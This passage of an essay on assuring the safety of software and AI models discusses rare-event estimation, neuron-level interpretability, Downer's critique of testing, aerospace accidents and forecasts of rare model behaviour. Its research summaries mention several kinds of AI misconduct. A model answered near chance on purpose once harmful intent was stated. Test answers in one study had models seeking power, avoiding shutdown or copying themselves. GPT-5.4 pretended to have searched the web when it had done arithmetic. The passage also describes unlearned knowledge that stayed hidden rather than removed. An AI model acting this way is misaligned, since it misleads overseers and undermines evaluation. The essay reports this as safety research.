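Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs and that ARC's extrapolation tended to overestimate, because the two parts of the internal state were not really independent. Their method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, if a tenth of the internal states pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on through nine thresholds, the event has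 a probability of one in a billion. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than ARC's extrapolation in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, as they might in a safety assessment, ARC's tendency to overestimate became an advantage.

These methods all begin by running the model on samples. ARC now wants to calculate a network's average behaviour from its structure instead. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities,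 whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But this estimate depends on independence, which failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs. If the three conditions always occurred together, the catastrophe would be a trillion times more likely.

Neyman and colleagues don't expect people to understand these explanations. An explanation might be as large and unreadable as the network, and an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. Their *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, with a suitable explanation, such a calculation can always do at least as well as random sampling with a similar amount of computation. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, admits that ARC has no precise definition of the "mechanistic" calculations it wants. Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles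 observed behaviour, even for a single component.

The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate. Suppose the input follows a standard bell curve and the neuron outputs the input, or zero if the input is negative. The average output is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random samples instead would typically give an error of about 0.006. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method that estimates the average output of a network with many layers of such neurons without running the network. For wide networks, the method was more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

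However, those networks had random weights and had not learned anything. Hilton compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction, and expects the next step, following the network as it learns, to be much harder. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several other mathematical problems, again without learned parameters.

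ARC also hoped to prove that structural estimates can always do slightly better than sampling. Doing better than sampling is a precise property, unlike being "mechanistic", so AI systems could have searched for estimators that have it. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and they consider it only slight evidence against that principle. They had spent about a person-year on the stronger conjecture and now think this was a mistake, partly because AI would probably be able to settle it soon.

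Winer lists what ARC would still need before it could estimate how often a real model causes a catastrophe. ARC needs estimators that work for many kinds of network, and tools that detect structure as training creates it. It also needs a description of the inputs a public chatbot receives (the operational profile), which people know only through a large collection of examples, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour (the specification). These last two are among the oldest problems in software safety, and even a complete explanation of a network would not solve them.

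### What the parts of an explanation are

Explaining a network in terms humans can understand requires choosing which units to explain. Single neurons can be hard to explain because some respond to apparently unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, an idea called *superposition*. They began training a second network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the first network's activity into cleaner units called features.

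This second network is only an approximation. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that putting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation of the features could therefore describe a noticeably worse model than the original.

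In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this detour was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata audited the language model Qwen3-32B for *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, 7 per cent had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 per cent remained unexplained. On this view, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things grew from one idea. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

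Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the auditor ignores. Critics quoted in an MIT Technology Review article, summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

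Goodfire's follow-up made the claim easier to test. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model, then tested whether the descriptions could predict when those neurons would activate. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The descriptions also helped a model write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. These predictions cover new inputs, but they concern single neurons and not what the whole model will say.

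In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a separate study published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap measured what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This figure does not test Cammarata's 90 per cent, because a neuron could contribute one concept at a time but different concepts in different cases.

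Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off to see whether the model would get a fact wrong. They usually had to change many neurons, but most had a recognisable connection with the fact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found that explanations built from neurons need no more units than those built from sparse-autoencoder features. Together, these results make neurons a much more reasonable starting point for explaining a model than they seemed in 2024.

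However, being able to read each neuron is not enough to understand the model. Winer points out that deception, like all thinking, would depend on how the components interact, so a researcher could inspect every neuron, find each one harmless and still miss the deception. The number of interactions also grows with the model. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of their model increased its loss by only 2.9 per cent. A pseudonymous researcher applied the same limit to 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

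### The part that the explanation leaves out

An explanation can account for nearly everything a model does and still omit the behaviour that matters for safety. If a model's loss is 2.00, a rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.058. In the earlier example, learning the instructions for a weapon changed the loss by 0.000003, about 19,000 times less. Tigges and colleagues' score would therefore be almost the same even if the remaining activity could no longer produce the instructions. Bushnaq suspected that someone could destroy 95 per cent of the mechanisms in a model as large as GPT-4 without changing its output much, because the other 5 per cent might handle most common cases. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) contrasts Goodfire's results with one of the field's original aims, anticipating harmful behaviour in unexpected situations.

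Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's group had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour. One reason is that recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output.

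A partial explanation can still refute a claim that a model is safe, because one dangerous mechanism is enough. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and may cite its low score on a test of that knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had supposedly unlearned facts useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap could reach this conclusion without understanding the rest of each model. If they had found no hidden knowledge, it could still have been somewhere they had not looked.

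Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that is independent of its answers. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. Someone who saw only these answers might have concluded that the model did not know the subject. But when the researchers suppressed a single internal feature associated with refusing requests, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. The model had kept the knowledge, which matters to anyone measuring a dangerous ability.

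Finally, an explanation can help testers decide which inputs to try first. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, they would start with the 2,401 sequences in which copying is unreliable. They would also need to test other sequences, because an average network in that experiment gets about 13,400 wrong. Even if it failed on all 2,401, more than four-fifths of its mistakes would be elsewhere.

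## The view that hidden assumptions defeat both tests and models

All the methods described so far depend on assumptions. Testers assume that their inputs resemble those in real use, and the seL4 proof holds only if the hardware behaves as the developers' model predicts. John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, thinks that nobody can find and check all such assumptions. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he concludes that tests and models cannot show in advance that a complicated new machine will almost never fail. He writes mainly about airliners and nuclear reactors, but the argument would apply equally to software.

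### Firing chickens into an engine

Before the FAA approves a new jet engine, engineers bolt it to a stand, run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) described the rules at the time. The engine had to take in one four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds, and a volley of sixteen three-ounce birds. It failed if it caught fire or threw pieces of blade through its casing. With the smaller birds, it also failed if it lost more than a quarter of its power.

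Critics have disputed nearly every choice in this test. The rules fixed the birds' weight but not their species, so chickens could stand in for gulls and ducks. When a cormorant badly damaged an engine in 2004, the airline explained that cormorants are meatier and bonier than other birds. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, far more than the sixteen used in the test. The cannon fired the birds at 200 knots, although aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that faster birds would put less stress on the critical part of the blade, but the pilots' association called this an unproven assumption. No test used a flock of large birds such as geese.

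Engineers could settle any one of these disputes with another test, but they would then have to decide whether the new test was realistic. Philosophers call this the *problem of relevance*. A test differs from real use in more ways than testers can examine. To dismiss the rest, they need a theory of which differences matter, and they can check that theory only with further tests. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) extends the argument to mathematical models and simulations, whose builders must also decide what to leave out.

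Small differences between a test and reality matter when a machine may fail only once in a billion hours, but do little harm when it may fail once in a thousand. Someone can therefore hold this view and still accept that engineering usually works. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, agrees with a fellow scholar's remark that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer also describes a "march of nines" in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To get from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent reliability, engineers have to allow for events that occur once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000, and every further nine makes the events that matter ten times rarer. The reliability researchers in London reached a similar conclusion by calculating that a 1 per cent doubt about a very strong claim can account for nearly all the risk.

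### Multiplying small probabilities

Aircraft manufacturers multiply small probabilities, as the advocates of voting among software versions did. Two independent parts that each fail on one flight in 10,000 should both fail on only one flight in 100 million. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, collected cases in which this reasoning went wrong. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash and lost all four engines, which restarted after it glided to a lower altitude. The industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same mechanics had serviced all three engines and left the same seals out of each.

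One part can also destroy another. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's controls. Downer gives a hypothetical example in which spare engines make an aircraft more dangerous. Suppose the aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft, either to an explosion or to a complete loss of power, is 2.8 per cent. With four engines, a complete loss of power becomes very unlikely, but the extra engines make an explosion more likely, and the total chance rises to 3.9 per cent.

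Engineers know about these problems, so they shield engines from each other and search for common causes of failure. But they cannot measure any dependence that remains when failure rates are so low, as Butler and Finelli argued about software. Downer therefore objects to the calculation and not to the spare engines.

### A reasonable belief that was false

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) proposed the term *epistemic accident* for an accident that happens because engineers held a false belief for good reasons. He now calls it a *rational accident*. His main example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a 5.5-metre strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane.

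Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels separated by reinforcing straps meant to stop a tear from spreading. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that inspectors would find any crack well before then. To test the fuselage, they pressurised and depressurised half a section 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, and no major cracks appeared. But the test section was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, and salt water had seeped in where the glue was defective and corroded the metal. Tiny cracks around a row of rivets suddenly joined into one long crack, which the straps did not stop.

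Downer distinguishes rational accidents from the "normal accidents" described by the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which several ordinary faults happen to coincide, as at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The same coincidence will probably never recur, but a false belief about metal will cause the next ageing aircraft to fail in the same way until somebody corrects the belief, so engineers can learn a lot from a rational accident. Downer expects more rational accidents in novel designs, where engineers have had less time to discover their mistakes.

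It is not always clear which false beliefs were reasonable. The official investigators criticised Aloha's maintenance, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had defects that made their skin crack. Somebody could have tested a badly glued section. Downer answers that this difference between the test and reality stood out from countless others only after the accident. That may be true, but if every mistaken assumption counts as reasonable, no accident could be evidence against his theory.

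### Why airliners seldom crash

If Downer is right about tests and models, the safety of airliners needs another explanation. Thousands of aircraft of one type may fly for decades, long enough to compare their safety record with what regulators required, and the record has usually met those requirements. Downer's explanation is that regulators rely much less on tests and calculations than they appear to. They look at how earlier airliners performed, satisfy themselves that the changes in the new type will do no harm, and expect it to be about as safe.

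This works because new airliners are very similar to old ones, a policy Downer calls *design stability*. Manufacturers adopted computerised controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both promised large fuel savings. Fleets also fly enough hours for very rare problems to appear, and investigators work hard to explain each one. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1954, investigators found that the square windows concentrated stress at the corners, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Many of these lessons concern a particular detail, such as how metal weakens around one arrangement of rivets, so they remain useful only if that detail stays the same.

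Downer's account is compatible with the statistical one, in which regulators start with high confidence in a new aircraft type and its fleet grows gradually. The type's resemblance to proven aircraft could justify that initial confidence. Airliners have also been analyzed unusually thoroughly, so their safety record cannot show how much stable designs contributed to it. Regulators require a failure rate below a certain limit, so a good record shows that their forecasts were not too optimistic, but not that they could predict the actual rate.

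Downer cites Concorde as evidence that this success does not transfer to new designs. Concorde differed from other airliners in its wings, materials, speed and altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. A single crash is weak evidence for this, because an aircraft that crashes on average once in a million flights has about a 5 per cent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000.

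Downer's case about nuclear reactors rests on their limited operating experience, not on a single accident. The world had only about 400 reactors in 2011, of several fundamentally different types, and builders adapt each plant to its site. Downer estimates that even if all 400 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined experience would be about a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that the US regulator requires. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said that the designs of those plants had little bearing on the safety of others. Downer argues that, by the same logic, accident-free years at one plant are not evidence about another. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators can also use operating experience.

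He accepts that some things are known about reactors, since a few accidents can refute a claim of extreme reliability, although confirming one would take enormous experience. He cites estimates of one serious meltdown per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, or one every three to nine years for 400 reactors, and reports that this is far more often than official assessments predicted. He would like governments to study the consequences of meltdowns and prepare for them instead of treating them as too unlikely to consider.

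### Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

If Downer's argument also holds for software, the worst failures of carefully built systems should come more from false assumptions than from coding errors. Rushby's four claims provide a way to sort these failures: the requirements are right (claim 1), the assumptions about the world are true (claim 2), the specification is sufficient (claim 3) and the code meets it (claim 4).

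The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), a navigation computer tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the computer shut down. The backup computer ran identical software and had already failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed an error message as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

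The false assumption was that the number would always be small enough. This was true of Ariane 4, which used practically the same software, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. Claim 2 therefore failed. Claim 3 failed too, because the specification left out the new rocket's trajectory and required the computer to shut down after any such error. The supplier had followed the specification, so the trouble did not begin with a coding error. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, denied that errors in specifying or designing the software were the real causes, and treated the accident as a lesson in systems engineering.

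Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A new software function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator NTSB, identifies Boeing's failed assumption that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted MCAS command and counter it immediately. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the expected response time as three seconds.

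Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the aircraft's stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Because Boeing expected pilots to cope, it classed the hazard as "major", a less serious rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. Claim 2 failed again, this time because Boeing was wrong about how pilots would respond.

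The MAX is an awkward case for Downer. He does not count its crashes as rational accidents because he attributes them to avoidable design shortcomings, even though Boeing's assumptions followed FAA guidance. The aircraft was also a modified version of a design with decades of service. Boeing added MCAS because larger engines had changed the aircraft's handling, and the older 737s' record could not reveal the new danger. Downer acknowledges that regulators cannot define exactly what counts as a light modification. Ariane 5 presents a similar difficulty, because its engineers deliberately kept software that had worked well on Ariane 4 but was now running on a different rocket.

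### Searching for faults in proved software

Famous accidents are a poor test of Downer's view, since investigators can nearly always find a mistaken assumption behind them. Systematic searches for faults are a better test, because researchers can examine both proved and unproved code and count the faults they find in each.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random programs and translated each one with several compilers. Each valid test program had only one correct result, so if the translated versions disagreed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. In CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found six faults that silently produced wrong code, all in an unverified part. Two more faults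 came from the formal model of a processor, which lacked a limit on a 16-bit number. The developers had assumed that another program would reject any number that was too large, and it did, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reports no wrong-code faults in CompCert's proved middle stages, although every other compiler tested had faults in the corresponding part. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the tests could no longer find any wrong code in CompCert's development version.

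Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and testing it, the researchers found 16 faults. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved code to the operating system and the network. For example, one proof assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice, but the connecting code did not prevent duplicates. Three faults were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools, which could accept an incorrect program. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no faults in the proved protocols, which are the rules the computers use to coordinate.

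| Case | What was wrong | Rushby's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha 243 | Belief that cracks would grow slowly | 2 |
| Ariane 5 | Belief that a number would stay small | 2 |
| Ariane 5 | Trajectory left out of the specification; shutdown required after an error | 3 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Belief that pilots would respond at once | 2 |
| CompCert, 6 faults | Errors in unproved code | 4 |
| CompCert, 2 faults | Incomplete model of the processor | 2 |
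| Distributed systems, 11 faults | Connecting code did not behave as the proofs assumed | 2 for the proved part, 4 for the whole system |
| Distributed systems, 3 faults | Incomplete or incorrect specifications | 3 |
| Distributed systems, 2 faults | Tools that could accept incorrect programs | Evidence for 4 was unreliable |

The searches suggest that proof removes most faults from whatever it covers, and that most of the rest are in assumptions, specifications and the code around the proof. The compilers' raw fault totals are not directly comparable, because GCC and LLVM are much larger than CompCert and do more. But the absence of faults in CompCert's middle stages is hard to explain except by the proof. These results support Downer's view of where danger remains, but also show how much rigorous analysis can achieve. He calls such analysis vital but says it stops being sufficient long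 before engineers reach the reliability of an airliner.

### What a searching review can find

Engineers can reply that a good review would have found many of these assumptions. The Ariane inquiry recommended that reviewers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and check the range of every variable. It also recommended that reviews include experts from outside the project and examine the substance of each argument, rather than just confirm that the required checks were done.

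The Ariane reviewers would have needed little imagination to anticipate the fault, because engineers had already identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. The engineers protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that caused the failure, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and believed that those three would stay within their limits. Several project partners agreed to this, but the code did not explain the decision, and the volume of documents effectively hid it from outsiders. A ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would also have exposed the fault. The project had planned to include the real navigation units in its full simulations but dropped the idea in 1992.

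Boeing's assumptions about pilots were known too, and someone could have tested them with the faulty sensor. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focuses on the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it can automatically detect 13 of the 16 faults they found.

Downer would say that hindsight makes this look easy. That answer is persuasive for the volcanic ash, which nobody had considered, but much weaker for Ariane 5, where engineers had considered the danger and wrongly dismissed it. Software reviewers have an advantage because they can go through a program variable by variable and ask what limits each value, whereas they cannot list everything that might happen in the world. A thorough review could therefore make software much safer, but the reviewers would not know how many assumptions they had missed, and a claim of one failure in a billion hours depends on that number.

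### Predictions made in advance

Both sides mostly argue from systems whose outcomes they already know. A better test would be for engineers to publish their predictions before a system enters service. They would list the assumptions they had found, how often they expected the system to fail, and how confident they were. Independent investigators would later compare these predictions with the service record, including systems that did well as well as those that failed.

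Suppose that engineers are 90 per cent confident, for each of 20 unrelated systems, that no serious design fault will appear in the first five years. They should expect about two of the systems to have such a fault. If their confidence was justified, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of six or more, so that many would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The investigators would also check whether each fault came from an assumption on the published list. Better checking could have prevented the faults that did. If most came from assumptions that nobody had listed, Downer's case would be much stronger.

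The comparison should include both novel and familiar designs. Downer's account implies that predictions will be good for designs that closely resemble their predecessors and poor for new ones, even if the engineers are equally careful. Someone who trusts analysis would expect careful engineers to do nearly as well with new designs. Such a study could not confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, but it could show whether engineers' confidence is justified for less demanding reliability claims.

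### Software replaced every few months

Many programs accumulate operating experience much faster than reactors or even airliners. If the public has ten million conversations a day with a chatbot and 90 days pass without a dangerous answer, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about three such answers per billion conversations. But if the developer replaces the model every three months, this evidence is complete only when the model is about to be replaced. How much of it applies to the next version depends on how similar the two are.

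When engineers change an ordinary program, they can list the changed lines and work out which other parts depend on them. They also have to check whether the program's surroundings have changed, which the Ariane engineers failed to do. When a developer retrains an AI model, nearly all of its weights may change, and nobody can list the behaviours affected. On Downer's account, the retrained model is more like Concorde than like the next conventional airliner, even if it keeps the same name and job. Good results from the old model would still be some evidence about the new one, but much weaker evidence than an unchanged system's own record.

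A developer following the airlines' example could change less at a time and keep each version in service for longer. It could keep the guards and other software around the model the same when the model changed, to build up experience with them. It could also look for the cause of every serious failure and test later versions in the same situation, although a lesson about one model's weights might not apply to the next. Aircraft manufacturers gave up profitable innovations for decades to keep their designs stable, and a software company that copied them would have to accept similar delays.

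## Whether tested behaviour predicts untested behaviour

People test a system to learn what it will do later, on inputs nobody has tried and perhaps after somebody has altered it. Much of the disagreement about software safety concerns when test results justify such a prediction. Littlewood accepts the prediction if future inputs follow the same operational profile as the tests. Downer doubts that anyone can know which differences between a test and real use matter. Advocates of proof and advocates of understanding the design want evidence that does not depend on future use resembling past tests.

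A developer may want to predict how a model will behave on more inputs of the kind already tested, on inputs of a new kind, or after further training. Testing could predict one of these well and another badly.

### More inputs of the same kind

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot a thousand requests, once each, and gets a thousand harmless answers. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.3 per cent. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that got a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on the fiftieth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a request produces a given behaviour the request's *elicitation probability*. Researchers can estimate it by sending the same request many times. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, they can instead calculate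 it from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

Two queries that both passed the test may have very different elicitation probabilities, perhaps one in a million and one in fifty. Much of the risk comes from the worst queries, and the more queries people send, the worse the worst one is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that if *p* is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* queries, −ln *p* often shrinks by roughly the same percentage each time *n* grows tenfold. As *p* rises toward 1, −ln *p* falls toward zero.

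In the made-up example below, it halves each time. The developer has measured the first three rows and extrapolated the other two.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 1 in 2.7 |

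If every query fits this pattern, a test that runs 1,000 queries once each has about a 9 per cent chance of producing the behaviour at least once, while 100,000 queries from the public would produce it about nine times. The developer can predict these failures from the elicitation probabilities, which contain information that a count of zero failures does not include.

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, convert each to −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under this theory, the distributions of the highest values from many different distributions tend toward one of three types, and one of these, the Gumbel, produces the line. The theory does not determine which type applies to a language model, so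 Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with scaling laws and then check whether it fits.

The researchers tried the method on two kinds of behaviour, misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they had an AI model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then measured how likely several Claude models were to reveal a particular piece of information. For misaligned actions, they gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Some of the answers involved the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

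When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted that some query would work more than half the time, although none had done so in the test.

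A tenfold error would be unacceptable when designing a beam, but a forecast with that error is much better than a bound that allows anything from zero to thousands. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. A public chatbot can receive billions of queries, and Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far but lacked the resources to check.

They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Even without attackers, a rare type of query can make the forecast wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) calculates that if a fraction ε of queries belong to a special type, the chance that none appears among *m* test queries but at least one appears among *N* later queries is about e^(−*m*ε) × (1 − e^(−*N*ε)). If one query in 100,000 is special,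 the chance is 99 per cent for a test of 1,000 queries followed by a million later ones. If the special queries behave unlike the rest, like the secret password in ARC's example, the ten highest scores will not reflect them.

OpenAI has compared similar forecasts with real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations people had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and later counted the same kinds in the new model's conversations with the public. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later result. When a kind of misbehaviour changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84 per cent of the time.

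The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again on the test equipment, and found that differences between that equipment and the live system caused most of the large errors. If the equipment had matched the live system perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the test messages came from an earlier model's users.

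Advocates of testing have a good case that tests can predict everyday misbehaviour. They have long warned that the system's surroundings must stay the same, and here changes in those surroundings matter more than changes in what people ask. Williams and colleagues do not extend the claim about prediction to catastrophes, which may be too rare to appear in a simulation.

### New kinds of input

Engineers can test a beam at a few loads and infer how it will behave at all the loads between them, because a small change in load causes only a small change in the beam's response. In trained networks, a small change in input can often cause a large change in output. Researchers have known since 2013 that an image classifier can mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice.

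Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen in a continuous system. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron multiplies half of these numbers by 0.01 and the other half by −0.01, then adds up the results. Suppose also that every number in the photograph changes by 0.01, either up or down. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the neuron's sum typically shifts by about 0.04. If every change pushes the sum in the same direction, the sum shifts by about 15, nearly 400 times as much.

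The network's output still changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which is the property Chaudhuri and colleagues looked for in programs. But the multiple is so large that this limit guarantees almost nothing. A tester who adds random specks to photographs will find the network steady, while someone who searches for the worst change may find it quickly. Random tests can therefore be a fair guide to how a network handles dust on a camera but a very misleading guide to how it handles an attacker.

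Text can't be changed as slightly as an image can, because the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a token. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to the end of eight questions in 200 different ways, then gave the altered questions to models they had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on harmful examples. The additions left the meaning of the questions largely unchanged. But when another AI model rated the answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating for a single question typically varied by 52 to 74 points between additions, depending on the model. These models already misbehaved some of the time, so an ordinary chatbot's answers may vary much less.

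The variation was partly predictable. Li and colleagues fitted a formula to the models' internal activity on other questions and used it to predict which additions would make the answers worse. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates of theory, but correlations of this size don't establish a limit on how bad an answer can get.

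Smaller changes in the inputs seem to make predictions less accurate but not useless. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent private ones. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts based on the old conversations still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given way 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictors built on general scales of ability also did worse on new benchmarks but remained well above chance.

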